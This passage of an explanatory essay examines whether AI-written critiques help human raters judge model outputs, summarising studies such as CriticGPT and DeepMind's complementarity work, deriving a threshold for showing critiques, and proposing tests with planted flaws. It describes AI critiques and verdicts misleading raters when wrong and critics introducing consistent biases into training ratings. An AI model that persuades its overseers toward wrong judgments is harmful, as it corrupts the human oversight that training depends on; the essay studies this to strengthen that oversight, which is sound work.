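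The gap suggests that the critic can direct people to answers worth a second look. It doesn't measure accuracy, because the critic chose which answers people reviewed in the first group and reading a critique may itself lower a rating. In the other 76% of cases, the critique made no substantial difference, so most of these critiques were effective false positives by Google's standard. Showing them would still pass the simple break-even rule if each took 5 minutes to check and a corrected rating were worth 60 minutes of work.

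One experiment tested the raters' verdicts directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, only one of which passed all the tests, and had 20 minutes to identify it without running code. Showing them critiques of both solutions made no significant difference to their accuracy. The critic, an early version without the search, could not find the bugs in the failing solutions. Critiques may help more now that models are much better at programming. But this was the paper's only test against a known right answer, and the researchers acknowledge that they otherwise assumed catching more bugs leads to better training data.

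### Which kinds of help mislead raters

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured raters' verdicts in more detail. Raters decided whether single sentences from the Gemini model's answers were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict and a confidence level. This output resembles a critique because it combines a judgment with arguments for it, though it may also conclude that a sentence is accurate.

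The researchers concentrated on 280 sentences about which the assistant was unsure, and where it was right only 60.5% of the time. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table shows how often raters in three of the groups were right:

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All sentences |
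|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The 45% is implied by the other published figures. When raters saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points when it was right and fell by about 16 when it was wrong. Showing only a verdict and a confidence level also significantly reduced accuracy when the assistant was wrong. Showing an argument for each verdict neither helped nor misled raters. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the arguments because there was so much to read.

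Raters relied too much on the assistant even though the instructions and the display both told them it could be wrong. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right, but the assistant's wrong verdicts misled them too.

Only the search results with quoted evidence significantly improved overall accuracy. When the researchers tested the same pool of raters again, after they had become more practised, unaided accuracy on these sentences had risen to 74%. The evidence no longer helped, and showing everything, including the confidence level, lowered accuracy to 70%. A company that tests its critiques on beginners may therefore choose a display that makes its experienced raters less accurate.

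The best results came from dividing the work, as Facebook does with Zoncolan's warnings. Google DeepMind accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of raters who had seen the evidence. This was 91.3% accurate on the full set of 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The 91.3% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences.

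Two 2026 studies show how an average can hide this problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues took questions a model was unsure about and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. Accuracy rose by 17 points when the model's answer was right, but did not rise significantly when it was wrong. People tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

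Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, showed raters three candidate answers in random order. The 3,957 questions included some on spotting deception and unsafe plans. The accuracy of a majority vote of three raters barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But on questions the model got wrong, where a company most needs human raters, accuracy fell from 37% to 21%.

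Shi and colleagues say their comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the drop. The three studies are not fully independent, since Rishub Jain worked on all of them. None of the studies tested a plain list of flaws.

### A rater has to answer

A developer who distrusts an analyzer can stop reading its warnings, but a rater who distrusts the critiques still has to submit a rating. The rater may dismiss every critique, or agree with every critique because that is the quickest way to finish, and either would look like normal work in the company's records.

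Careless agreement is the better documented of the two. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to do extra work whenever they marked a figure as wrong corrected fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones. Bonuses had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The form that CriticGPT's contractors used had a similar bias, since deleting a comment took work and keeping it took none. A fairer form would require the same amount of work to accept or reject a critique, though none of these studies tested that.

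People behave more like developers when they are free to ignore the help. In 2025 *ICLR*, a large AI conference, gave researchers AI feedback on their reviews of each other's papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes the randomised trial, in which over 20,000 reviews received feedback. The system withheld feedback on another 829 reviews because that feedback had failed automatic reliability tests. Reviewers could leave their reviews unchanged, whereas a paid rater starts with an empty form and has to fill it in. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 27% of the reviewers updated their reviews.

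### A rating leaves nothing to check

A developer's fix can be checked by running the tests or the analyzer again, but a rating can't be checked this way. Companies often judge raters by how well they agree with each other, but a shared critique can make them agree for the wrong reason. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who saw the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four ratings in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a company that saw such close agreement might conclude that its raters had become more reliable.

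A much larger experiment found a similar effect with labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from conversations. Those who saw a model's suggestions tended to follow them. They felt more confident but did not work faster, and on average they rated the suggestions between somewhat and very helpful. When the researchers used these labels to grade the same model, its score went up. A "useful" button beside each critique would have the same weakness, because raters misled by a critique will click it too.

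If a filter hides a correct critique, a flawed answer may get a high rating, and training will then reward the model for similar answers. Hiding a correct warning leaves a fault in only one program, where a test or a user may still find it. One wrong rating matters little among thousands, since random errors partly cancel out. A filter that always hides critiques of the same kind of flaw is more dangerous, because the resulting errors all shift the ratings in the same direction.

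False critiques can do the same. If a critic objects whenever code opens a file for reading only, and raters believe it, a model trained on their ratings may learn to avoid good code. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of this kind. No experiment described here trained one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, so the size of either effect is unknown.

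### Persuasion instead of annoyance

A false warning from an analyzer mostly wastes a developer's time and tries their patience. An AI critique comes with a fluent argument, so it can also change the rater's mind. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Students in the gauge experiment made most of their errors by believing false alarms, even though those alarms came with no argument.

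Raters can resist false critiques. CriticGPT's contractors deleted many of the problems it invented, but they could run the code and spent most of an hour on each task. Google DeepMind's raters spent about four minutes judging each sentence. The studies differ in many other ways, but it seems likely that raters need time and a way to check critiques to filter them well. If so, a company that uses critiques to speed up its raters may remove the conditions that make critiques safe to show.

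### A threshold that includes being misled

The break-even rule from the start needs another term for raters. Let V be the value of a right rating instead of a wrong one. Suppose a valid critique has a chance *h* of turning a wrong rating into a right one, and a false critique has a chance *m* of turning a right rating into a wrong one. The benefit B of a valid critique is then h × V, and the cost of a false one, besides the time C spent checking it, is m × V. Showing a critique is worthwhile if

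**p × h × V − (1 − p) × m × V > C**, or equivalently **p > (C/V + m) / (h + m)**.

Suppose checking takes 5 minutes, a right rating is worth 60 minutes of work, and half of valid critiques correct a rating that would otherwise be wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on *m*:

| Chance that a false critique misleads the rater (*m*) | Critique must be valid with a probability of at least |
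|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 30% | 48% |
| 50% | 58% |

A critique with a 40% chance of being valid is worth showing if false critiques mislead raters 10% of the time, but not if they do so 30% of the time. A company can therefore get better results from the same critic by presenting critiques in a way that makes false ones easier to reject. The risk of being misled is also a reason to set a strict limit for raters, and it mostly doesn't apply to developers. The rule gives thresholds of around 50% even if bad critiques never reduce the attention people give to later ones, and any lost attention would raise the thresholds further.

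In Google DeepMind's figures, seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. Ignoring checking time, such help improves accuracy overall only if the assistant is right more than about 53% of the time. It was right 60.5% of the time, so raters gained only about 2.5 points overall. If a right rating is worth 60 minutes, that gain is worth roughly 1.5 minutes per sentence, and reading the assistant's output could easily take longer.

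As with warnings, p falls as flaws become rarer. If a critic objects to 80% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones, 73% of its critiques are valid when 40% of answers are flawed. If the model improves until only 10% of its answers are flawed, the valid share drops to 31%, below the 48% threshold in the table. A threshold set on one model's answers may therefore be wrong for the next model's.

### How to measure effective false positives for raters

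Google's definition of an effective false positive, a warning that leads to no positive action, would count the worst outcome for raters as a success, because a rater who believes a false critique does act on it. The outcomes need separate counts:

| | Rater lowers the rating | Rating stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Critique is valid | Useful | Rater ignored it or already knew |
| Critique is false | Rater misled | Time lost |

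The right-hand column corresponds to Google's effective false positives. To fill in the table, a company has to know which critiques are valid and what ratings people would have given without them. It could find out by mixing test cases into raters' normal work.

Some of the test answers should contain planted flaws, as in the two OpenAI studies. Raters would see each of these answers with a valid critique, a false critique or no critique, chosen at random. The results would show how often valid critiques help, but only for flaws like the planted ones. In the CriticGPT study, the planted bugs were more serious and harder for people to spot than the bugs raters had found in ChatGPT's own code.

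Other test answers should be flawless, and raters should see some of these with a false critique. A fall in the average rating would then show how often critiques mislead people. Code that passes thorough tests would be a good choice, since an earlier rater's judgment that an answer is "flawless" is clearly not enough. *EduPanel* (2026) comes close to this design. Twelve experts rated teaching videos, first alone and then with AI scores. The researchers had changed some of these scores by at least two points and left the rest unaltered as controls. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

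The company should also vary the threshold and the cap at random, as in the experiment suggested earlier for teams of developers. One group of raters might see only critiques with at least a 60% estimated chance of being valid, and another might see everything above 30%. If the second group responded less often to the high-scoring critiques that both groups see, that would be evidence of lost attention. The company should randomize by rater rather than by task, because lost attention carries over from one task to the next.

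If raters in the strict group catch 45% of planted flaws, each group needs about 370 planted flaws for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 35%. With four planted flaws among each rater's first 40 tasks, that means more than 90 raters per group, and somewhat more if raters differ a lot in skill.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Some raters could give a first rating before they see the critique, so the company can see what changed. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) worked in this order to keep a model's labels from influencing their first judgment. Experts could also judge a sample of individual critiques, including ones the threshold had hidden. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists gave separate judgments on whether each criticism of a paper was correct, significant and supported by evidence. Separate judgments distinguish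 false critiques from trivial ones, which need different remedies.

Researchers have tried some parts of this plan, while others are only inferences from the evidence on developers and raters:

| Proposal | What researchers have tested | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Plant flaws | Critiques help people find more of them (Saunders and colleagues, McAleese and colleagues) | That ratings become more accurate |
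| Add flawless controls | Experts saw altered and unaltered AI scores (*EduPanel*) | How often false written critiques lower ratings of flawless answers |
| Show evidence without a verdict | It helped new raters check facts, but not practised ones (Jain and colleagues) | That it works for critiques of code or long answers |
| Ask for a rating first | Annotators have worked this way (*WhoSaidIt*) | That it stops false critiques from misleading raters |
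| Vary thresholds and caps at random | CriticGPT's search varied the number of comments, but not for people rating training data | That extra bad critiques reduce attention to good ones |
| Set the threshold with *h* and *m* | Nothing directly | The whole rule, including the invented values |
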